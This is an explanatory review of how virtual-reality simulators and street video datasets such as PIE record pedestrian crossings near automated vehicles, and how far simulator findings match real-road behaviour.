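# Virtual reality as a source of data on pedestrians around automated vehicles, and how far its findings transfer to real video

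## How is pedestrian behaviour recorded in virtual reality, and why?

Traffic researchers use simulators to study pedestrians in the laboratory. A person stands at the edge of a computer-generated street, sees vehicles approach and decides whether to cross, while sensors record what the person does. In 2003, researchers were already using headsets to study how children and young adults cross roads. The equipment has since become much cheaper, and much of the interest has moved to automated vehicles (AVs), which steer and brake themselves in the situation studied.

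An AV has to anticipate what pedestrians will do because it cannot stop instantly, and at 50 km/h it covers about 14 m every second. Human drivers manage this partly by exchanging small signals with pedestrians, such as a glance or a half-step back. Kalatian and Farooq (2021), in *A context-aware pedestrian trajectory prediction framework for automated vehicles*, point out that this exchange is lost without a driver, so the vehicle must predict pedestrians' movements from its sensor data. They focus on mid-block unsignalised crossings, which are crossings between junctions with no traffic light, and expect these to become more common as cautious AVs do. They also cite a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was crossing between junctions. The official report noted that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

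A developer who wants to avoid such failures needs many recorded crossings, especially near misses. These are scarce on film, and researchers may not stage them with real cars. Weng, Mukoya and colleagues (2023) write in *Evaluating a VR System for Collecting Safety-Critical Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* that jaywalking and near-collisions are hard to film for both logistical and ethical reasons, and that children and disabled pedestrians seldom appear in the data.

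Each way of collecting data has a drawback. Street video shows people on real errands, but the researcher is limited to what the camera happens to catch. After cleaning the Toronto dashboard-camera dataset PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation), Kalatian and Farooq found only 47 mid-block unsignalised crossings. A test track gives the researcher control and uses real cars, but participants must be kept out of their way. In *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments* (Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues, 2021), participants in a test on a campus car park near Munich took only one step forward to signal that they would cross. Other researchers hide the driver, for example inside a costume that looks like a car seat, so that passers-by meet an apparently empty car on an ordinary street. The reactions are real, but the hidden driver will not let an encounter become dangerous.

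Questionnaires are cheaper and can describe any future street, but most respondents have never encountered the vehicles they are asked about. In *Virtual Immersive Reality for Stated Preference Travel Behaviour Experiments*, Farooq, Cherchi and Sobhani (2018) asked 42 people in Montréal and Toronto to choose between a junction with traffic lights and ordinary cars, and one without lights where AVs give way to pedestrians. Half preferred the AV street after reading a description, fewer than 40% after watching an animation, and 70% after walking through both streets in virtual reality. Farooq and colleagues attribute the rise to greater realism, but everyone read the text first and wore the headset last, for ten trials, so practice alone may have changed some answers. The result does show that opinions about an unfamiliar vehicle shift a good deal with the way researchers present it.

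Virtual reality goes further than a better picture. The person acts, and the computer logs the action under conditions that the researcher has chosen.

### One crossing in the Toronto simulator

Farooq's laboratory in Toronto developed the Virtual Immersive Reality Environment (VIRE), which works as a loop of four parts. Programmers build a street in a game engine, the software that draws the scenes in a video game. A traffic simulation moves the vehicles using the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its own speed and its distance to whatever is ahead, so that a car can keep a safe stopping distance from pedestrians as well as other cars. A headset shows the scene and refreshes it at least 90 times a second. Motion sensors track the participant's position and send it to the traffic simulation, which adjusts the vehicles in response.

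The sensors in the 2018 version covered 4.5 by 2 m, which is enough for one traffic lane and a strip of pavement but not for two 3 m lanes. Farooq and colleagues note that other hardware can extend this area.

Between April and September 2018, the laboratory took the system to the public. According to *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (Kalatian and Farooq, 2020), each adult volunteer first filled in a questionnaire about age, travel habits and earlier experience of virtual reality, then spent five minutes getting used to the headset. This training included learning to recognise an AV by its empty driver's seat and the box-shaped laser sensor on its roof. The computer then chose 15 of 90 scenarios at random.

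Each scenario starts with the participant standing on a virtual pavement at a marked crossing as vehicles approach. The participant is told to start crossing when it feels safe. They get no other prompt, and may set off at once or let a dozen cars pass. The approaching vehicles brake when they detect that the participant has stepped into the road, and drive on once it is clear. Every 0.1 s, the system records the participant's head orientation and the coordinates of the participant and the vehicles, from which the distance between them can be calculated.

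Adults went through each of their 15 scenarios twice, which made 30 crossings in about half an hour. A pilot test had shown that people tired after that. Children and teenagers did each scenario once.

The scenarios differ in nine variables:

| Variable | Levels |
|---|---|
| Speed limit | 30, 40 or 50 km/h |
| Minimum time between vehicles | 1, 1.5 or 2 s |
| Lane width | 2.5, 2.75 or 3 m |
| Road type | one-way, two-way, two-way with a median |
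| Traffic | human-driven, mixed, fully automated |
| Braking of AVs | one, two or three stages |
| Traffic flow | 530, 750 or 1,100 vehicles per hour and lane |
| Time of day | day or night |
| Weather | clear or snowy |

The three flow rates correspond to one vehicle every 6.8, 4.8 and 3.3 s on average, so comfortable gaps are only occasional on the busiest street. AVs brake in one or two stages. In one-stage braking, the AV decelerates evenly until it stops. In two-stage braking, it slows to half its speed over half the distance to the pedestrian, then brakes again over the remaining distance if the person is still in the way. Human-driven cars always brake in one stage.

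There are more than 8,700 possible combinations, far too many to test, so Kalatian and Farooq had five people go through 30 random scenarios each and fitted a rough model of waiting time to the results. They then used the model to pick the 90 scenarios expected to give the most information about it. The recordings were later also used to predict walking paths, although the scenarios had not been chosen for that purpose.

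In total, 180 people took part at a university, a public library and two municipal buildings in and around Toronto. They included summer school pupils aged 9 to 15. The sites were deliberately varied because simulator studies usually recruit people near the laboratory, who are mostly healthy students. Of the 180 participants, 160 completed at least one task, 113 of them adults and 47 children or teenagers.

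Kalatian and Farooq kept 2,291 crossings for their analysis of waiting time. Just over half began within two seconds of the start, and only 6% after more than 20 s. They left out the children, whose reactions to the headset and the AVs they found too unpredictable to clean in the same way as the adults' data. They also removed every crossing in which the pedestrian cleared the vehicle's path by less than 1.5 s, which makes sense in a study of how long people wait before a safe crossing. But two of the main reasons for using virtual reality were to observe dangerous encounters and to include people whom other data miss, and this analysis excludes most of those encounters and people.

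### Headsets, projection rooms and what newer systems log

VIRE uses a head-mounted display (HMD), a headset that shows a virtual scene on screens that move with the wearer's head. The main alternative is a CAVE, a room-sized simulator that projects the scene onto large fixed screens around a person who can walk between them. Schneider and colleagues built the same street in both, which makes them easy to compare.

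Their CAVE consisted of ten projection modules that formed a corridor in which people could walk up to 7 m. Cameras tracked markers on each participant's helmet so that the computer could redraw the street from the right viewpoint. People in a CAVE can see their own legs and feet, but people in a headset can see them only if the computer draws them. The HMD group therefore wore extra trackers on the feet and belt and held a controller in each hand, and the software used these to work out the posture of a virtual body. The headset showed each eye a separate image, which gave a sense of depth that this CAVE lacked, but it limited the field of view to about 110 degrees.

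*Data and data collection methodologies for the development of computational models* (Dozza, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2023), a report from a European research project on AVs, compares the practical merits of HMDs and CAVEs. An HMD is cheap, needs little more than an empty floor and blocks out the real room completely, so the wearer can turn right round and still see the virtual street. However, it causes more motion sickness and unsteadiness than a CAVE. A CAVE costs more and takes up more space, and the illusion breaks when someone looks towards a side with no screen. An HMD is clearly better for recruiting large and varied samples, because researchers can carry it to public places such as libraries.

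Position and head direction give only a limited description of a person about to cross. Drivers also notice a pedestrian's shoulders, stride and hesitation, and recent systems try to capture more of this. At the University of Leeds, pedestrians in a CAVE wore 14 motion trackers from head to feet while a second participant drove the approaching car through the same virtual street in a linked driving simulator. Dozza and colleagues note that this set-up was limited because the driver saw the pedestrian as a cluster of pink spheres. Other groups use headsets with built-in eye trackers, which record where pedestrians look as well as which way their heads are turned.

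In *JaywalkerVR*, Mukoya, Weng and colleagues (2024) built a system on CARLA, an open-source simulator for testing self-driving software. It tracks people over a range of about 10 m in each direction and records positions and rotations 20 times a second. Eighty people walked through four situations: jaywalking on a two-lane road, passing parked cars, a four-way stop and the entrance to a car park. Mukoya and colleagues argue that earlier simulators, in which people steered a figure with a keyboard, could not reproduce someone watching for traffic and waiting for the right moment, because a keyboard doesn't record head turns. But their own system tracks only the headset and animates the virtual legs to match walking speed, so it doesn't record the participant's actual stride.

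The simulators differ just as much in what the vehicles do. In VIRE and JaywalkerVR the cars respond to the pedestrian, while in the Versailles experiment they held a constant speed whatever the pedestrian did. *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (Tran and Parker, 2024) describes two experiments with a cordless headset in a space of 8 by 5 m, enough for a street with two full lanes. In one, an AV began to yield 13 s into each trial. In the other, two real people stood 10 m apart on the same virtual pavement, each represented by a full-body figure, and had to work out which of them the AV was stopping for. A scripted vehicle gives every participant the same stimulus. A vehicle that reacts is closer to a real negotiation, but the traffic then varies between participants, and people may learn after a few trials that the car always stops.

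### From positions to measures

The raw log is a list of coordinates. To compare crossings, researchers reduce it to a few quantities, most of which concern the time between two vehicles.

Gap acceptance is the decision to cross in the time interval between two vehicles, and the acceptance rate is the share of offered gaps that people take. Experimenters usually fix the gap in seconds and vary the speed, because a 4 s gap is 33 m long at 30 km/h and 56 m long at 50 km/h. If people accept the 56 m gap more often, they are probably judging by distance.

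Crossing initiation time (CIT) is the time between the first vehicle passing the pedestrian and the pedestrian's first step. It is negative if the pedestrian steps out while that vehicle is still partly in front of them. A low or negative value usually means that the pedestrian decided to cross before the gap opened.

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between the pedestrian's leaving the vehicle's path and the vehicle's reaching that point. It measures how much was left over. For a second car that keeps its speed it follows from the other quantities:

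PET = gap − CIT − distance ÷ walking speed

If a pedestrian starts crossing 0.2 s into a 4 s gap, after the first car has passed, and has 3.5 m to cover at 1.4 m/s, the walk takes 2.5 s and the margin is 4 − 0.2 − 2.5 = 1.3 s. Kalatian and Farooq's rule would exclude this crossing from the data. If the same person had started 0.3 s before the first car was fully past, the margin would have been 1.8 s and the crossing would have been kept. With a 2 s gap and the original start, the margin is −0.7 s, which means a collision unless the driver brakes or the pedestrian runs.

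The formula fails when the car reacts, because a braking vehicle arrives later than the gap implies. The margin then has to be calculated from the recorded positions of the car and the pedestrian. The formula was the only option in the Versailles and Munich experiments, however, because participants took a single step and never crossed. Schneider and colleagues measured each participant's normal walking speed beforehand and used it to calculate when that person would have been clear of the car. Their PET values therefore describe a hypothetical crossing at normal speed and don't account for people hurrying when a car is close.

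Experimental setups differ in how they detect a pedestrian's first step. On the test track, a light barrier registered the participant's leg, while the CAVE system tracked only the head, which follows the leg with a short delay. Schneider and colleagues estimated this delay at about 0.1 s and corrected for it in both simulators. In a later version of the same experiment, described in *VR Pedestrian Simulator Studies at Home*, Maruhn (2021) gave participants a cardboard holder that turns a smartphone into a simple headset. This headset cannot track walking, so crossing initiation time (CIT) ended when the participant pressed a button.

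Differences in how studies define a measure are easy to miss when comparing results from several laboratories. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) gives the example of crossing time. One team measured it from when the AV began to brake and another from when the pedestrian began to walk, but both published the result under much the same name.

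### Two meanings of "naturalistic"

Kalatian and Farooq describe their recordings as naturalistic, a word that traffic researchers use in two senses. In the older sense, naturalistic observation, nobody sets up the situation, and the people recorded do what they would have done anyway. Dozza and colleagues divide such data by whether the sensors are fixed at a site, such as a junction, or mounted in a vehicle that people drive in their everyday lives.

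In simulator research, "naturalistic" describes how participants move. Tran and colleagues use "naturalistic walking" for crossing the virtual street on foot, as opposed to stating the decision aloud or pressing a button. Naturalistic virtual reality is therefore virtual reality in which people physically walk and choose for themselves when to cross. VIRE is naturalistic in this sense, but it contains no naturalistic observation, because the researchers chose the street, the traffic and the snow, and asked each participant to cross thirty times in a row.

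Dozza and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off, in which more control over the conditions gives cleaner data but makes it less certain that the data represent behaviour on the street. Researchers have to test case by case how far a particular simulator departs from real conditions.

### Absolute and relative validity

Such tests assess validity, the degree to which behaviour in a simulator matches behaviour in reality. Maruhn sets out the usual distinction between absolute and relative validity. A simulator has absolute validity if it gives the same values as the street, such as the same walking speed, and relative validity if it gives the same direction and order of effects even though the values differ. For example, if looking at a phone slows people from 1.4 to 1.2 m/s on a real road and from 1.2 to 1.0 m/s in a headset, the headset has relative validity for the effect of the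 phone but lacks absolute validity for walking speed.

The same dataset may be good enough for one project and misleading for another, depending on the kind of validity each needs. A city that wants to know whether a median shortens the wait at the kerb needs only relative validity. An engineer who uses recorded crossings in a model that predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second needs something closer to absolute validity, because an automated vehicle uses the predicted positions and times to decide when to brake.

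### How common the method has become

Schneider and Bengler (2020), in *Virtually the same?*, collected 87 studies from the preceding decade that used virtual traffic to examine pedestrians. The number of studies doubled between 2014 and 2015, and about two thirds of the experimental tasks involved crossing a street. Their review covers all kinds of traffic, whereas Tran and colleagues looked only at AVs and pedestrians, searched four databases up to November 2020 and included 31 studies.

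All 31 studies used headsets. In 23 of them participants crossed a street, and in the other eight they answered verbally or with a hand-held controller. The virtual streets were mostly simple. In 29 studies the participant dealt with one vehicle at a time, 27 had one-way traffic, two mixed AVs with human-driven cars, and only one varied the weather and the light. The Toronto campaign was unusually varied by comparison, with snow, darkness, two-way roads and mixed traffic, and its 180 participants were a large number for the field.

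Validation of the method has lagged behind its use. Schneider and Bengler found few thorough validation studies that would support applying its results to real traffic. Tran and Parker report that only 13% of the same 31 studies measured presence, the participant's feeling of being in the virtual place, and that 39% measured motion sickness.

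## What do recorded street videos such as PIE show, and what do they leave out?

To test whether a simulator is valid, researchers need a record of real crossings to compare it with. Many of the public recordings of pedestrians come from cameras behind the windscreens of moving cars. An automated vehicle's cameras have much the same view, so developers also use these videos to train and test software that predicts what pedestrians will do. Gaps in the footage therefore weaken both the comparison with virtual reality and the tests of that software.

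### What PIE contains

Kalatian and Farooq took their real-world test data from PIE, which a group at York University in Toronto recorded. Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (*PIE*, 2019) mounted a camera with a 157-degree lens below a car's rear-view mirror and filmed more than six hours of driving downtown. They filmed by day, in sunny or overcast weather, on narrow, crowded streets and on wide boulevards with few people. The video runs at 30 frames a second, and about a third of its 909,480 frames are annotated, according to York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* page.

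PIE's annotators picked out 1,842 pedestrians close to the road who might interact with the driver. They drew a box around each person in every frame from when the person came into view until they went out of view, an average of 401 frames, or about 13 s. They also noted whether the person was walking or standing, looking at the traffic, crossing, or partly hidden. Other boxes mark traffic lights, signs, zebra crossings and vehicles. A sensor connected to the on-board diagnostics recorded the car's speed, heading and GPS position in sync with the video.

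The speed record is an advantage over older footage. Stepping off the kerb in front of a car doing 40 km/h is a different decision from stepping off in front of one that is rolling to a halt, but the two can look much the same on film. The action labels are less detailed. Yao, Atkins and colleagues (2021), in *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction*, found only "standing" and "walking" as basic actions and had to combine them with the crossing and intention labels to get seven categories, including waiting and going towards the crossing point.

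*Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) points out that the filming car is standing still in many of PIE's frames. A static camera makes pedestrians' movements easier to predict, and someone who walks past a stopped car does not have to judge the gap to that car.

### How viewers decided what pedestrians intended

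Rasouli and colleagues distinguish actions such as walking, which annotators can check against the video, from intentions, which are states of mind that an observer can only infer. To find out what pedestrians intended, the team would have had to interview them on the street and watch what they did after the car had passed. They considered this infeasible, so they asked other people to judge the pedestrians' intentions from the video.

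For each of the 1,842 pedestrians, the PIE team cut a clip of about 3 s that ended shortly before the encounter. They marked the person with a red arrow and froze the first and last frames for 4 s each. Viewers saw the clip once and answered "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale from a definite no to a definite yes. Five people in the laboratory rated every clip. Workers in Canada and the United States added ten answers per clip through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For their prediction model, the team rounded the average answer to yes or no.

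Rasouli and colleagues report very high agreement, with intraclass correlations of 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. But these figures describe the reliability of a whole group's average. The Spearman–Brown formula converts them to the reliability of one rater:

r = R ÷ (k − (k − 1) × R)

Here R is the group figure and k is the number of viewers. This gives about 0.87 for a single laboratory viewer and 0.57 for a single online viewer. One online viewer is therefore a fairly unreliable judge of what a pedestrian wants, and much of the labels' stability comes from averaging across viewers.

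Viewers can also agree about whether a pedestrian intends to cross and still be wrong. Bus stops near a crossing confused them, as did people busy with their phones. Fifteen viewers might all mistake a man waiting for a bus for someone about to cross.

In PIE, viewers thought that 1,410 of the 1,842 pedestrians wanted to cross, but only 512 of these crossed in front of the car and 898 did not. (York University's page now gives 519 and 894.) Some of the 898 must have let the car pass and crossed behind it, while others may never have wanted to cross. Since the record ends when a person leaves the picture, nobody can tell how large each group is. Rasouli and colleagues find it reassuring that only two people crossed after viewers had judged that they did not want to. That is a fair check on whether viewers missed people who wanted to cross, but the video can't show how often they wrongly judged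 that someone wanted to.

In *PSI*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to the question PIE's viewers were asked. They distinguish a general plan to cross a road from the intention to step out now, in front of a particular car. Someone walking to a shop on the far side may have the plan for several minutes and the immediate intention for a second or two. An AV has to react to the immediate intention, but PIE's viewers could have had either in mind when they answered. Each viewer also gave only one answer per pedestrian. Jing and colleagues note that researchers commonly apply such a label to every frame, even though people change their minds as a car comes closer.

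Jing and colleagues' dataset, PSI (Pedestrian Situated Intent), draws on a driving study in which cameras in 110 volunteers' cars recorded a year of everyday trips. The researchers identified more than 3,000 encounters in which the car and pedestrian would at some moment have collided if both had kept their speed and direction, and drew 196 of them at random. Between 9 and 24 licensed drivers then watched each 15 s clip and marked, frame by frame, whether they thought the pedestrian intended to cross in front of the car, did not intend to, or they were unsure. The average disagreement stayed below 20% in 58% of the clips, but more than 30% of the clips had at least one moment when no answer had a majority. The labels are viewers' impressions, and Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their US-centred data may not generalise to other cultures.

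Another extension, *PIE++*, keeps PIE's definition of intention and adds reasons for each label. *Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?* (2024) describes 4,950 such annotations for the pedestrians labelled as wanting to cross. The reasons make the labels easier to examine but, like the labels, they come from people watching the video.

### Older and newer street videos

*Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2016) introduced PIE's predecessor, a dataset that labels the behaviour of both drivers and pedestrians to show how they respond to each other. Its 346 clips come from about 240 hours of driving, most of it in Kremenchuk, Ukraine. Some show rain, snow or darkness, which PIE lacks. However, most of the pedestrians with behaviour labels intend to cross. Choosing clips this way produces many crossings per hour of video, but it makes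 the dataset a poor guide to how often people at the roadside cross.

For IDD-PeD, Bokkasam and colleagues recorded dense traffic in India by day and night, mostly in places without signals or marked crossings. They labelled whether each pedestrian and the filming car influenced each other. They describe pedestrians who keep adjusting their speed and path, or stop halfway across, because drivers seldom give way even at crossings. Prediction models score worse on these videos than on PIE or JAAD.

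| Dataset | Place | Footage | Pedestrians with behaviour or intention labels | Speed of the filming car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD (2016) | mostly Ukraine | 346 clips of 5 to 15 s | 686 | described in words only |
| PIE (2019) | Toronto | over 6 hours | 1,842 | measured for every frame |
| PSI (2025) | United States | 196 clips of 15 s | 373 | measured once a second |
| IDD-PeD (2025) | India | selected from over 100 hours | over 5,000 | measured ten times a second |

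### What the camera does not record

A person drove the car that filmed PIE, so pedestrians who looked at the windscreen saw a driver. Their reactions are evidence about ordinary traffic. Even with more footage of this kind, researchers could not see how the same people would have reacted to an empty driver's seat.

PIE gives positions in pixels, which are difficult to convert to metres. In a simple camera, a point's horizontal position in the image is f × X ÷ Z, where X is its sideways distance from the camera's axis, Z is its distance ahead and f is a constant of the lens. If 1 m spans 100 pixels at a distance of 10 m, it spans only 25 at 40 m. A pedestrian who walks 1.4 m sideways in a second then moves 140 pixels at 10 m and 35 at 40 m. The pedestrian's bounding box also shifts when the car turns or approaches, even if the pedestrian stands still.

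The *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE)* repository on GitHub includes the camera's parameters, which help correct lens distortion, but a single camera does not measure depth. Kalatian and Farooq call the lack of lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, PIE's main drawback.

Prediction errors have the same problem. Rasouli and colleagues' location-only model had a mean squared error of 636 over the next 1.5 s, which corresponds to roughly 25 pixels. On the scale above, that is 25 cm for a pedestrian at 10 m and 1 m for one at 40 m. Researchers can calculate walking speed and post-encroachment time directly from a headset's log, but with video they have to estimate distance first.

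PIE does not record eye movements either. An annotator judged from the picture whether a person was looking at the traffic. Direct looks at the filming car seem to be rare, since *Do Pedestrians Pay Attention?* (2021) reports that fewer than 180 of PIE's pedestrians look at the camera. Some of the others may have glanced at the car too quickly or from too far away for the video to show it.

The biggest difficulty in identifying causes from recorded street video is that nobody controls the conditions. Kotseruba and colleagues describe a woman who approaches the kerb looking at her phone, looks up, and slows down because a car is still moving. The car slows, and she speeds up and crosses. The driver may have braked because she looked up, or might have braked anyway.

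More footage alone does not show whether a car's speed affects a pedestrian's decision to cross. If people cross more often in front of slow cars, the low speed may have encouraged them, but drivers may also have slowed because they saw someone about to cross, or the slow streets may be the narrow ones. Researchers can adjust for road width, which is visible in the video, but not for how hurried each pedestrian was. In the Toronto simulator, the computer assigned speed limits and lane widths without regard to who was about to cross, so differences between the scenarios are much easier to interpret.

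### The search for mid-block crossings

To find mid-block unsignalised crossings, Kalatian and Farooq searched PIE and three datasets recorded with lidar: Lyft Level 5, nuScenes and Waymo. For the lidar datasets they wrote seven filters:

1. The pedestrian appears in front of the car.
2. During the scene, the pedestrian appears on both the left and the right of the car.
3. The pedestrian is moving.
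4. The pedestrian's path makes an angle of 45 to 135 degrees with the car's path.
5. The car's own direction changes by less than 60 degrees.
6. The pedestrian is less than 50 m away.
7. The two paths intersect.

The researchers note that the last filter has to be loosened because the scenes are short and often end before the car reaches the crossing point. They then watched the remaining videos. PIE needed no filters because its labels already identify crossing pedestrians and the type of crossing.

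| Dataset | Starting point | Left after filtering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft Level 5 | 350 scenes | 20 | none, after watching the videos |
| nuScenes | 8,143 pedestrians | 200 | no final count; some were in car parks or private driveways |
| Waymo | 23,056 pedestrians | 55 | 55 candidates |
| PIE | 1,842 pedestrians, 517 of them crossing | labels used instead | 47 crossings |

The Waymo figure is best treated as approximate, because Kalatian and Farooq report that removing 100 people from 280 left 211, when it should have left 180. The filter for turning cars cut the Waymo candidates from 117 to 55. When a car turns, people on the pavement pass across its field of view, so to the software they appear to be crossing.

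The filters also drop pedestrians who wait at the kerb until the car has gone, because they never appear on both sides of it. A study of gap acceptance needs data on these people as much as on those who cross.

Even so, PIE yields only about one usable crossing for every eight minutes of driving, all in daylight and dry weather, which leaves very few for any single type of street. The Toronto headset experiment, by comparison, produced 3,276 crossings.

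Kalatian and Farooq searched a Waymo release of 1,950 scenes. The separate Waymo Open Motion Dataset, first released in 2021, might yield more because it has 103,354 scenes of 20 s, or about 574 hours. It also gives the positions of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in real-world coordinates rather than pixels, though these may or may not be accurate enough for studying behaviour.

### Errors in the recordings

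Some errors come from the annotators. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, inspected sample frames from many driving datasets. In one PIE frame, two clearly visible people are crossing but have no annotation, and everyone who is annotated is labeled as not crossing. Other boxes are in the wrong place, and in JAAD a cyclist is labeled as a walking pedestrian. These individual examples do not give an error rate, but such errors matter more when the whole sample is 47 crossings.

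Other errors can come from the software that turns sensor data into paths. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, checked the dataset against independent video. In January 2023 they filmed driverless taxis around Phoenix, Arizona, from a helicopter with a high-resolution camera, extracted the vehicles' paths from the video and measured the error of their method against points on the road. They then compared three manoeuvres with the same ones in the Waymo data: setting off at a green light, braking to a stop behind another car, and changing lanes.

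The Waymo data differed from the other measurements in queue headways, braking and lane changes. In Phoenix, driverless taxis crossed the line about 2 s after the human-driven car ahead of them, a shorter interval than any in the Waymo data, although there were only seven cases. For human drivers, Zhang and colleagues used an older set of measurements from three American junctions, where the second car in the queue followed the first after 2.31 s on average, compared with 2.89 s in the Waymo data. The differences in braking and lane changes remained after a correction for the helicopter's measurement error. Overall, the Waymo data contain too few short headways and too little hard braking.

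The statistical evidence on braking and lane changes is weaker than the published p-values make it look. The braking test treats 29,450 distances between pairs of episodes as independent, but all of them involve the same 38 Phoenix episodes. The lane-change comparison uses only 13 Phoenix episodes. The cause of the differences is also uncertain. The Phoenix recordings are newer and come from one city, so the taxis may have been running different driving software. Waymo's processing could also explain the differences, because it uses frames from before and after each moment to produce smooth paths and can remove abrupt changes along with the noise. Zhang and colleagues say that their comparison cannot separate these explanations.

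They tested only vehicles, but the pedestrians' paths in the dataset come from the same kind of processing. If it smooths away a car's sudden braking, it may also smooth away a pedestrian's half-step back from the kerb. Unsignalised crossings would also be hard to identify, because the state of the traffic lights is missing or unknown in 71.7% of the raw records, according to a later study that Zhang and colleagues cite.

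## Do people cross a virtual road as they cross a real one?

Researchers can directly test whether people cross a virtual road as they cross a real one by showing them the same traffic in both settings and measuring the same behaviour. Few have done this, because it takes real cars, a faithful copy of a real place and a task that is safe in front of a moving vehicle. When Schneider and colleagues planned their experiment, they knew of only two comparable studies, each with a single approaching car, and their results conflicted. More comparisons have appeared since, but the results still conflict on whether virtual reality makes pedestrians bolder or more careful, partly because the experiments gave people different tasks.

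### The same gaps on a test track, in a CAVE and in a headset

Schneider and colleagues tested 90 healthy adults aged 20 to 35, with 30 on the car park near Munich, 30 in the CAVE at Versailles and 30 in a headset. In each trial two cars drove past from the right at a steady 30 or 50 km/h, between 1 and 5 s apart, and the participant stepped forward if the gap seemed long enough to cross. Each participant faced every combination of speed and gap twice.

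People on the test track accepted 47.5% of the gaps, people in the CAVE 45.0% and people in the headset 36.0%. Almost nobody in any setting took a 1 s gap and almost everybody took a 5 s gap, so the settings differed mainly for the gaps in between. Most people on the track took a 4 s gap, but people in the simulators took it less often, and headset users often refused 3 s gaps too. The CAVE's total is close to the track's partly because people in the CAVE took more of the short gaps and fewer of the long ones.

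People also set off later in the simulators. On the track, those who accepted a gap mostly stepped out before the first car had completely passed, so their crossing initiation time was negative. In the simulators the median was about zero at 30 km/h and positive at 50 km/h. In Schneider and colleagues' statistical model, the delay relative to the track for a 3 s gap is 0.40 s in the headset and 0.44 s in the CAVE at 30 km/h, and 0.39 s and 0.51 s at 50 km/h. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 56 cm in 0.4 s. That hardly matters when deciding where to build a median strip, but software that predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second would be off by half a metre from this alone.

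A late start reduces the safety margin unless the person also chooses longer gaps. Headset users chose longer gaps, and only 2.8% of their decisions would have ended in a collision at their normal walking speed, against 3.8% on the track. CAVE users were nearly as willing to cross as people on the track but started later, and 11.5% of their decisions would have ended in a collision. The experiment thus found cautious crossing with the headset but risky crossing in the CAVE, which may explain why summaries of it differ. Spitzer and Graham's (2025) review of virtual reality in research on streets, *The Use of Virtual Reality to Alter Physical Activity*, cites Schneider and colleagues for riskier crossing in virtual reality, while Schneider and colleagues themselves stress how reluctant people were to cross. It is also unclear which type of simulator makes people bolder. Schneider and colleagues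 mention an experiment by Mallaro and colleagues (2017) in which headset users accepted smaller gaps than people in a CAVE.

The speed of the cars had a statistically significant effect on gap acceptance in both simulators but not on the track. People in the simulators accepted a gap of the same length in seconds more often when the cars were faster, as they would if they judged gaps partly by distance. Schneider and colleagues treat this difference between the simulators and the track as one of their main findings, but the evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. In the units of their model, the estimated effect of speed was 2.0 on the track, 3.0 in the CAVE and 3.1 in the headset, and the 95% confidence interval for the track ran from −0.4 to 4.6. All three estimates are positive, and the track's interval contains the other two. People on the track may well have responded to speed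 too, but less strongly, or in a way that a sample of 30 was too small to detect.

Each setting had different participants, so some of the differences may come from the people. The track group took part in Germany and the simulator groups in France. Schneider and colleagues doubt that the difference in country explains the result, because the little evidence available suggests that Germans are more patient than French people, yet the participants in Germany crossed more readily.

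The track was also only a stand-in for a street. Nobody crossed, and the participants there said they would take more risks in real traffic. People in the simulators accepted fewer gaps than those on the track, yet they tended to think they would be more careful in real traffic. If both groups were right, they would differ even more on a real street than in the experiment, even though the street would be the same for everyone. More likely, people are poor judges of how a test setting affects them.

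### Judging a single approaching car

In *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments* (Feldstein and Dyszak, 2020), 30 people did the same task on a real road and in a headset. As a car approached, they stepped back when it no longer seemed safe to cross. The study measured time-to-contact, the time the car still needed to reach the participant at that moment. According to Schneider and colleagues, it averaged 2.8 s on the real road and about 2 s in the headset. A pedestrian who needs 2.5 s to clear a lane would do so 0.3 s before the car arrived at the real-road average, but would still be in its path at the headset average.

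Each person did both versions, and Feldstein and Dyszak found no sign that the order or the participant's gender affected the decisions. A difference between groups therefore cannot explain the result, though it might in the Munich and Versailles experiment. Decisions on the real road followed time-to-contact, while decisions in the headset followed the car's distance and took little account of its speed. A person who always steps back when the car is 20 m away does so 2.4 s before it arrives at 30 km/h, but only 1.4 s before it arrives at 50 km/h. The speed effect in Schneider and colleagues' simulators is consistent with this.

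The experiments seem to contradict each other on risk, however. Feldstein and Dyszak's participants took more risks in the headset, while Schneider and colleagues' were more cautious. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people in virtual reality are slower to decide in either case. This could explain both results, because stepping back late counts as taking a risk and stepping forward late counts as caution, but neither experiment tested the idea directly.

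Bhagavathula, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *The Reality of Virtual Reality*, also put people in matching real and virtual environments. According to Schneider and colleagues, participants thought the virtual vehicles were going faster than the real ones, and their intention to cross was lower in virtual reality than the 26.5% recorded on the test track. *Virtual Reality as a Tool to Evaluate Pedestrian Safety* (2020), published by the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, appears to describe the same experiment but reports a closer match between the two environments. Participants' estimates of an approaching vehicle's speed and their sense of presence differed significantly between the two, but their intention to cross at a junction, distance estimates and ratings of how safe and risky crossing would be did not.

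The two accounts are compatible if the drop in intention was too small, or the sample too small, for a statistical test to detect it. But a test that finds no difference does not show that the environments are equivalent. To show that, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters and then rule out anything larger. *Virtual Reality as a Tool to Evaluate Pedestrian Safety* recommends the method only for vehicle speeds of 25 mph (40 km/h) and below. The scenarios with a 50 km/h speed limit in the Toronto experiment fall outside that range.

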